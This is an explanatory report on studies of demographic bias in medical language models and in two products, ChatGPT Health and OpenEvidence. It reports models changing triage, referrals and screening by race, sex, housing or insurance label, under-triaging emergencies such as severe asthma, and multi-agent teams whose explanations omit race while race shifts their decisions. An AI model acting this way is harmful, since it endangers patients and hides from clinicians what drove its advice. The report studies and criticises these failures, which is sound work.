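Two later studies, which share some of Omar's team, applied nearly the same design to narrower sets of symptoms. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 30 June 2025 with 100 synthetic clinic cases, each in 34 versions, and collected 136,000 answers. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. Compared with the control, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women and 1.49 times as high for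 patients on low incomes. If the models referred 30% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they referred 41% of Black homeless patients.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, asked twelve models about 100 synthetic emergency patients with dizziness. They repeated each question ten times and collected 2.04 million answers. This time the models referred patients with some of the same labels less often than the control:

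| Label | Change in mental health referrals, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Black transgender woman | −12.2 |
| Black and homeless | −9.1 |
| Homeless | −7.7 |

The models recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for patients labelled low-income. This difference, too, was in the opposite direction to the one in the 2025 *Nature Medicine* study.

The two specialty studies used different models as well as different symptoms, so it isn't clear which caused the reversal. A hospital that finds a bias in one clinic can't assume that the same label has the same effect in another. The gaps in the dizziness study were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and smaller when the case contained more diagnostic detail, plausibly because the label influences a model's answer more when the model has little clinical information.

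### Swapping men and women in triage

American emergency departments mostly rank patients on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who probably need no tests or procedures. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, asked five models for this level, then changed the patient's gender and first name and asked again. They report how often the level changed, and the ratio of cases where the woman got the less urgent level to cases where the man did. The table's last column, calculated from those two figures, shows how much more often women got the less urgent level than men did. The figures are for white patients.

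| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men | Net disadvantage for women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.5% | 2.14 | 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.9% | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.2% | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.4% | 0.91 | −0.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.1% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

Nemotron changed its answer most often by far when only the patient's sex changed, but the changes disadvantaged women about as often as men, so it looks more inconsistent than biased. DeepSeek changed its answer about a quarter as often but was worse for women, rating them as less urgent than otherwise identical men about twice as often as the reverse. This pattern held in every racial group.

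An average can also hide differences by age. Gemini-3-Flash's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44, slightly favouring women, but 2.13 for those aged 65 and over.

### Ten open models and sick children

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (October 2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The main test used 352 records from a children's emergency department. The researchers asked for an ESI level, added one phrase about the patient, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter at triage", and asked again. Beforehand, they ran each unchanged case five times and dropped one model, MedGemma-4B-PT, because it gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases.

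Across the remaining nine models, phrases about race or language changed the triage level in 4.6% to 71.7% of cases. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model steadier. The largest model in the study, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its answer in 53% of cases, and the least steady, MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, is a medical model.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the team had trained further on about 117,000 triage cases with levels assigned by nurses, was the steadiest. The extra training cut its flip rate across all types of added phrase from 16.0% to 5.3%. The model still raised the urgency of every case when told that the child was having a seizure, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore additions. But if the nurses who assigned the training levels treated some groups unfairly, the model could give steady answers and still repeat their bias.

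"Stable housing" changed 18.8% of the original Qwen2.5-7B's answers, nearly all to a less urgent level, while "housing instability" changed 18.2%, most to a more urgent level. Flip rates alone would have hidden this effect because they don't show the direction of the changes.

### Little evidence on insurance

The children's triage study is one of only two here that varied the patient's insurance. It reports insurance results for only two of its models, the original Qwen2.5-7B and the version with extra training. The table shows the study's percentages converted into numbers of cases out of 352.

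| Model | Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Commercial insurance | 65 | 5 |
| Original | Uninsured | 51 | 18 |
| With extra training | Commercial insurance | 27 | 3 |
| With extra training | Uninsured | 14 | 6 |

The phrases for commercial insurance and no insurance both lowered urgency ratings more often than they raised them, but the net effect was larger for commercial insurance. In the original model, a net 60 children were rated less urgent when described as commercially insured, compared with a net 33 when described as uninsured. If either group is disadvantaged, it is the insured. The study didn't include Medicaid, which covers many American children.

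Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases to three Chinese models (Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo) and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. The models suggested sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, which hurts the uninsured. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though Qwen was responsible for most of it. Insurance made no significant difference to recommendations for advanced imaging.

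A referral can be good for a patient who needs a specialist. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat, because Chinese hospitals risk losing money on patients who can't pay. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

This evidence is very thin. It covers five models, none of which was among the leading models at the end of 2026. The two studies looked at different decisions in different countries and found disadvantages for opposite groups. The evidence supports no general claim about whether language models recommend worse care to uninsured patients, and no claim about patients with Medicaid.

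### Race labels and teams of models

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, hoping that the copies will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (October 2026) tested whether this also corrects bias. They wrote five versions of each of 120 real cases from an American emergency department, identical except that the patient was labelled white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or given no race.

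Before any discussion, switching the patient's label from white to Black changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. Most of these changes gave the version labeled Black more urgent care.

| Model | Readings that changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
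| Qwen3-32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

Each model produced 1,440 readings, but they all came from the same 120 cases, so they are weaker evidence than readings from 1,440 separate cases would be. Even so, random variation is unlikely to explain why all five models leaned so strongly in the same direction.

The researchers then let teams of five copies of a model discuss each case for two rounds. They tried four structures: every copy read all the others' answers, each read its two neighbours' in a ring, each read only the previous one's in a chain, or all of them communicated through a central copy. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. In all 20 combinations of the five models and four structures, the Black version got more urgent care on average. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 ESI levels. A gap of 0.07 is equivalent to making 7 in every 100 patients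 one level more urgent.

Discussion made the gap larger in some teams and smaller in others, and no structure was best for every model. This isn't surprising, because discussion can correct a mistake that only one copy makes, but all five copies of a model share its biases.

### Why one version of a patient isn't enough

The models were about equally accurate for the Black and white versions of the cases. Wang and colleagues compared the models' answers with the triage level in the hospital's records for 60 of the cases, and the average error differed by no more than 0.034 levels between the two versions. Average errors can be this similar even when the label affects the recommendation.

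| | Correct level | White version | Black version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Second patient | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The model makes one mistake for each race, so an audit of accuracy finds no difference, even though the model rates the Black version of the patient as more urgent in both cases.

Someone who reviews the decisions one at a time won't find the problem either. A level 2 for the second patient is a little cautious, but a reviewer could easily accept it. To find the bias, the reviewer would have to run the case again with a different label and see that the same patient gets a level 3.

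In a separate run with two of the models, the researchers asked every copy to explain its answers. The team's triage level differed between the Black and white versions of the same patient in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations for those pairs mentioned race.

Discussion can even remove disagreement that might have signalled a problem. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black version more urgent than the white version, and the other two rated them the same. After one round of discussion, those two switched to the more urgent level, and the unanimous result would look like a confident decision to a doctor reading the record.

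### What closed the gap between versions

The researchers first tried to correct the final decision by telling the model in that step to ignore race and, separately, by removing race from the case description it read. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 levels, and some gaps grew. Race had already affected the five triage levels that the final step combined. If the copies recommend level 2 for the Black version and level 3 for the white version, deleting "Black" from the description doesn't change those levels.

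A more successful method gave each copy a different version of the same patient. One copy received a description of a white patient, another of a Black patient, and so on, while the final step used a description without race. When every copy received all the others' answers, the gap between the copies given the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where no step combined the five answers, the gap grew in three of the five models.

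These percentages measure disagreement within the team, not a remaining gap in its decision. The team makes a single decision from all five versions, so the explicit race label on the original record can't change it. The researchers also tested two simpler methods, leaving race out from the start and averaging the decisions for the different versions. The label can't change the decision under either method, and both removed the gap at about the same accuracy. For a hospital that only wants to stop an explicit race label from affecting triage, leaving it out is the obvious choice.

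That won't remove the other clues in a record. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 characteristics that could indirectly signal a patient's background. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could also work where such clues remain. But if the five versions differ only in the race label, they all contain the same clues, so researchers would have to vary those too.

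### Telling a model to be fair

The cheapest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. The results so far are mixed:

- In the *Nature Medicine* study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.
- In the children's triage study, the prompt listed race, language, insurance and housing among the facts that must not affect the level. The models' answers changed anyway. The researchers didn't test them without this instruction, so it may still have helped.
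- Wang and colleagues warned every copy about stereotypes and told it to give the same answer for every demographic group. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, it more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078 levels.

The warning may have backfired because it drew the models' attention to race, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

*Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested six models in November and December 2025 on two fictional epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. Each case had a richer and a poorer version of the patient. With no added instruction, the models gave the right diagnosis for the richer patient 58% of the time and for the poorer one 13% of the time. Telling them to disregard clinically irrelevant information cut this gap from 45 percentage points to 27 and the treatment gap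 from 25 to 8, and overall accuracy rose.

One model could account for most of the improvement in diagnosis. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from never diagnosing the poorer patient correctly to always doing so. That change alone would have raised the six-model average for that patient by almost 17 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 got worse. The study had only one diagnostic case, so it can't show whether either result would hold for other patients.

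More clinical detail seems a better remedy, though one striking result exaggerates how much it helps. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to act as an insurer's reviewer for patients with tongue cancer and approve either a costly operation that rebuilds the tongue with forearm tissue or a cheaper skin graft. Although the prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the model approved the costly operation for 60% of 30-year-old white men and 30% of 30-year-old Black men.

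When the researchers added details about the tumour, approval of the costly operation rose to 99% or 100% for every combination of age, sex and race. But the new text also stated that this operation should give better results, which practically gave the model the answer. Even with this text, the model approved the operation for 60% of patients who used illegal drugs, compared with 100% of those who didn't smoke, drink or use drugs.

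The racial gap also changed with the other details in the description. When the description gave the patient's social status instead of their sex, the model approved the operation for 57% of high-status Black patients and 24% of high-status white patients. A hospital or insurer therefore has to test a remedy on the model, wording and type of decision it plans to use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

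### When a label effect is unfair

Label effects are hard to judge partly because some labels carry clinical information, as sex does when a young woman has abdominal pain. Aljohani and colleagues treat race, language, insurance, income and housing as irrelevant to triage unless they affect how ill the child is or what staff can find out. They accept that a recent hospital stay, an ambulance crew's advance warning or concerns about safety at home can matter. The original Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency of 33% of cases when the researchers added safety concerns. They had instructed it in the prompt to ignore these concerns, but many doctors would want a child in danger seen sooner.

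Some of the supposedly irrelevant labels are debatable too. If a child's family needs an interpreter, the nurse may have missed something, so a slightly more urgent level could be sensible. Homelessness shouldn't make a sprained ankle more urgent, but it could be a good reason to keep a patient with pneumonia in hospital overnight. Race is easier to treat as irrelevant in these triage studies, because the researchers held the symptoms constant and a higher average risk in a racial group is weak evidence of how ill a particular patient is today.

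The second difficulty is that a model usually learns who a patient is from indirect clues, which in a real record may include a name, an address, a language or a nurse's comments. Wang and colleagues instead stated race explicitly, changing "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male". A model might treat the extra word as a sign that race matters to the case, or respond to it because its developers trained it to avoid discrimination. The test could therefore exaggerate the bias patients would encounter, or miss bias that depends on subtler clues. Like any label-swap test, it also misses bias caused by gaps in the records, such as a poor patient's undiagnosed illnesses.

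The third difficulty is deciding who is worse off. More urgent triage usually helps a seriously ill patient, but it can also lead to needless tests and make other people wait longer. Wang and colleagues argue that raising or lowering a patient's urgency is harmful when it depends on identity instead of need. They are right that this is unequal treatment, but their data don't show that patients labeled Black got the worse recommendations. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, and four of the five made slightly smaller errors when the patient was labeled Black. Those four may have been more likely to under-triage the same patient when labeled white.

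When a service is scarce, favoring one patient clearly disadvantages another. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested a GPT-5 chat model on 8 October 2025. In 30,618 comparisons, the model had to choose which of two patients should get a service such as a place with a complex-care team. The researchers told it that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. They estimated that, between otherwise similar patients, it would choose a Black patient over a white one 66% of the time, an Indigenous patient over a white one 81% of the time, and someone with a high-status job over an hourly worker only 31% of the time.

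Forcing a choice between equals exaggerates small preferences, because a model that leans very slightly one way can pick the same group every time. The forced choice also made the model sensitive to order, and the model chose whichever patient came first in 77% of comparisons. But the preference went beyond breaking ties, since the model also scored each patient's priority out of 100 and gave Black patients about 13 points more than similar white patients.

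Some people would defend giving priority to groups that have historically received worse care. A hospital could adopt that policy openly, explain it and let patients challenge it. When a model applies the policy without disclosure, the people responsible for the decision no longer make it. The model also applies the policy unreliably, since the GPT-4o reviewer in the cancer study favoured white men over Black men.

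## Two AI tools in use: ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

Most label-swap tests of language models query a general model directly. Patients and doctors usually use a model through a finished product, whose developer may have added instructions, sources or safety checks that change the answers. Researchers have tested two such products, ChatGPT Health, which advises the public, and OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. They found no clear sign that labels affected triage in either, although the ChatGPT Health test was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. In these tests, ChatGPT Health often gave patients of every group the same unsafe advice, and OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening far more often for some groups than for others.

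### How many people use them

ChatGPT Health opened in January 2026 as a separate tab in ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. In July OpenAI offered it more widely to American adults, renamed it "Health in ChatGPT" and moved it into the main chat, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. These figures cover all of ChatGPT, so they don't show how many people use the Health feature. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, but Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026)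 gives the same figure for ChatGPT as a whole.

The data on OpenEvidence are better. An October 2026 study in *JAMA* followed its use by 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the questions were about clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% were about diagnosis.

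*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the *JAMA* study, points out that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the study didn't measure whether the answers were right. It adds that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. Clinicians are less likely to notice a biased answer outside their field.

### The ChatGPT Health test

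Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the product from 9 to 11 January, within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined four changes:

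- The patient was Black, or the prompt gave no race.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
- A friend or relative played down the symptoms, or nobody did.
- The patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport, or the prompt mentioned none.

ChatGPT Health gave 960 responses. Each time, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had used published guidelines to set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

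When the emergency department was the only correct recommendation, ChatGPT Health instead advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses about patients who could safely stay at home.

The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more on 27 January. The table shows how many responses were under-triaged.

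| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta, combined | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six emergencies, the rate is 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

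### How large a difference the test could have missed

Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. The table covers the 14 vignettes that had a single correct answer and described a patient who needed a doctor within 48 hours. The odds ratios compare responses to the same vignette. The last column converts the odds ratios' confidence intervals into percentages for a hypothetical illness that ChatGPT Health under-triages half the time without the label.

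| Label | Under-triaged without it | Under-triaged with it | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Possible rate with the label, if 50% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 34% to 88% |
| Woman | 16 of 112 | 19 of 112 | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 34% to 88% |
| Barrier to care | 19 of 112 | 16 of 112 | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) | 12% to 66% |

So the results are compatible with ChatGPT Health missing the emergency for 88% of Black patients and 50% of patients whose race isn't stated, but also with a sizeable advantage for Black patients.

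The intervals are wide because most of the 224 responses carry little information. ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors on nine of the 14 vignettes, and 33 of its 35 errors came from three others. The nine error-free vignettes show that the labels did no harm when the answer was easy, but they don't show whether the labels matter when ChatGPT Health could give either answer. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point, that the system hadn't really been tested 960 times if most of the changes didn't affect its output.

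Ramaswamy and colleagues accept this in their reply to the reviewers, where they attribute the wide interval for race to sparse events "rather than demonstrated equity". In a draft passage in the same reply, they credit ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases", a stronger claim than the data support. They are more careful in the published abstract, where they write that the intervals don't exclude clinically meaningful differences.

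The test could detect a very large effect, because in the vignettes with two acceptable answers, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. The odds ratios for the labels there were 0.61 for Black patients, 1.38 for women and 1.63 for barriers to care, and none was significant. Like a flip rate, these odds ratios don't show which group got less urgent advice.

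The result on insurance is even weaker, because the analysis combined all barriers to care and gives no separate estimate for patients without insurance. If a lack of insurance made the advice less urgent and a lack of transport made it more urgent, the two effects could cancel out.

### The same unsafe advice for everyone

One vignette describes a 36-year-old who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. Blood tests show carbon dioxide building up, a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health advised white men, white women and Black women with these results to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

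A tool that advises patients in every group to stay at home during a severe asthma attack meets the definition of action fairness and would pass a label-swap test, but its advice still harms patients who follow it. Equal error rates can also harm groups unequally. If severe asthma attacks are twice as common in one group, the same error rate will harm twice the share of its members.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number, and these banners followed the same pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes about patients with suicidal thoughts, each under the same 16 conditions. In 12 of them, the patient's race, gender and access to care made no difference, because the banner appeared in every version or in none. It did not appear in any version of ten vignettes, including most of those in which the patient had thought of a suicide method.

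### The dispute over the 52%

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told CNBC that users are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*. The test didn't allow this, because it required a single-letter answer and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask for more information.

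There is good evidence that the test format affects the results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, though not ChatGPT Health, on the 60 vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the vignettes were rewritten in a patient's words, the rate was 50% with free answers and 21% with single-letter answers.

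Many of the free answers counted as under-triage were more sensible than this suggests. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. This was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies.

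This weakens the 52% figure a lot, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe or fair. Conditional advice also raises a fairness problem, because a patient with a regular doctor can follow "be seen today" more easily than one without insurance. A test that accepts only a single-letter answer can't measure whether a chatbot explains where an uninsured patient could go.

### OpenEvidence on the same cases

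Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts. It under-triaged the patient in 8 of 64 emergency responses (12.5%), all from vignettes without test results. Most of its errors were over-triage. It recommended too much care in 68% of responses about patients who could stay at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did. In 65 cases, all involving less urgent patients without test results, it declined to choose a level of care.

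OpenEvidence was also unaffected by friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. The study's abstract doesn't report the effects of race, gender or barriers to care, so the headline result isn't evidence that the triage was fair. Comparing missed emergencies between patient groups would be even harder than for ChatGPT Health, because OpenEvidence missed only eight. If six of them had involved Black patients and two white patients, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

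The prompts were also written as patient messages, but OpenEvidence is for clinicians. A doctor would probably describe the case differently and might already have examined the patient.

### Mental health screening by label

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a preprint from May 2026, tested OpenEvidence on 100 emergency department cases with 20 social and demographic labels, using the four kinds of question from the 2025 *Nature Medicine* study of language models. Recommendations for triage, tests and treatment were consistent across the labels, but those for mental health screening were not.

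| Label | Responses recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22% to 24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Unhoused | 78% to 87% |

The consistent treatment recommendations are reassuring, but the benchmark's "treatment" question is only about where to care for the patient. Clinicians who ask OpenEvidence about treatment often want to know which drug or procedure to use, and neither study tested whether labels affect that.

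The researchers also audited 193 of OpenEvidence's written explanations under a preregistered plan. They concluded that the difference lay in the explanations' structure and tone "rather than the recommendation itself". This is hard to reconcile with the screening rates, which measure recommendations and differ greatly. Their conclusion makes more sense for triage, tests and treatment, where OpenEvidence could recommend the same care for two patients but write about them differently. A difference in tone could still affect care if it changes how a doctor sees the patient, but the audit didn't test this.

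OpenEvidence's use of medical literature may contribute to the gap. Much of the research on homelessness concerns mental illness and addiction, so the word "unhoused" could lead the system to those papers even when the patient came in for a broken wrist. The preprint suggests that relying on literature may move disparities to a different part of the answer instead of removing them. A cited study can show that homeless people have a higher risk on average, but that does not establish that this patient needs screening.

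### Appropriate attention or stereotyping

Some of these groups have higher rates of mental illness, and many of their members have trouble getting care elsewhere, which supports screening them more. A few questions take little time, and missing a suicidal patient could be fatal. The size of the gap doesn't prove bias. Suppose screening is worthwhile when the chance of finding an unrecognised problem is above 10%. If that chance is about 20% for most homeless patients and 5% for most others, a fair rule would screen nearly all homeless patients and few others.

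The objection to these screening recommendations is that they seem to depend more on the label than on the patient's condition. The clinical details were the same across labels, yet OpenEvidence recommended screening for about four in five patients labelled unhoused, whatever had brought them to hospital. An emphasis on mental illness can also lead doctors to dismiss physical symptoms. OpenEvidence's recommendations for tests and treatment didn't dismiss them, but a doctor who reads its answer still might.

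The rate for Black transgender women is particularly hard to justify. It is about twice the rate for patients labelled transgender, so justifying it would require evidence that Black transgender women are much more likely than transgender patients in general to have an unrecognised problem. If such evidence exists, OpenEvidence should be able to cite it.

A hospital could settle much of this by screening a random sample of patients from each group, regardless of what the tool recommends, and counting the previously unrecognised problems. If screening found a problem in 30% of the unlabelled patients whom the tool flagged but only 5% of the homeless patients it flagged, the tool would be flagging too many homeless patients. If screening found many problems among unlabelled patients whom the tool had not flagged, the 9% rate would be too low, and the hospital would need to screen more people.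 It would also need to follow the patients to see whether screening led to useful treatment or delayed care for the problem they came in with.

Researchers could run a cheaper test, without patients, by adding a sentence to each case saying that the patient had a normal mental health screen last week. If OpenEvidence still recommended screening for most homeless patients but hardly any others, stereotyping would be the more likely explanation.

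Some extra screening of homeless patients is defensible on current evidence, but a rate of around 80% regardless of the complaint seems to be driven more by the mention of homelessness than by patients' needs.

### Newer versions and real patients

Both products have changed since these tests. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, which it says is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenEvidence does not appear to have replied publicly to either study, but it released three new models in September. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that its Darwin model answered every question correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. That score doesn't show whether the model's answers would change with the patient's label.

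The new version of ChatGPT Health also needs a different kind of test, because users who connect their medical records may reveal their race, insurance or psychiatric history without typing it. Researchers would have to change these details in the records as well as in the message, and let the conversation continue for several turns.

None of these studies observed what happened to patients. One of the journal's reviewers argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. If so, the missed emergencies would do less harm than the test suggests. But people without insurance may have more reason to ask a chatbot first, because an ambulance or a hospital visit could cost them a lot, and the same bad advice would then do them more harm.
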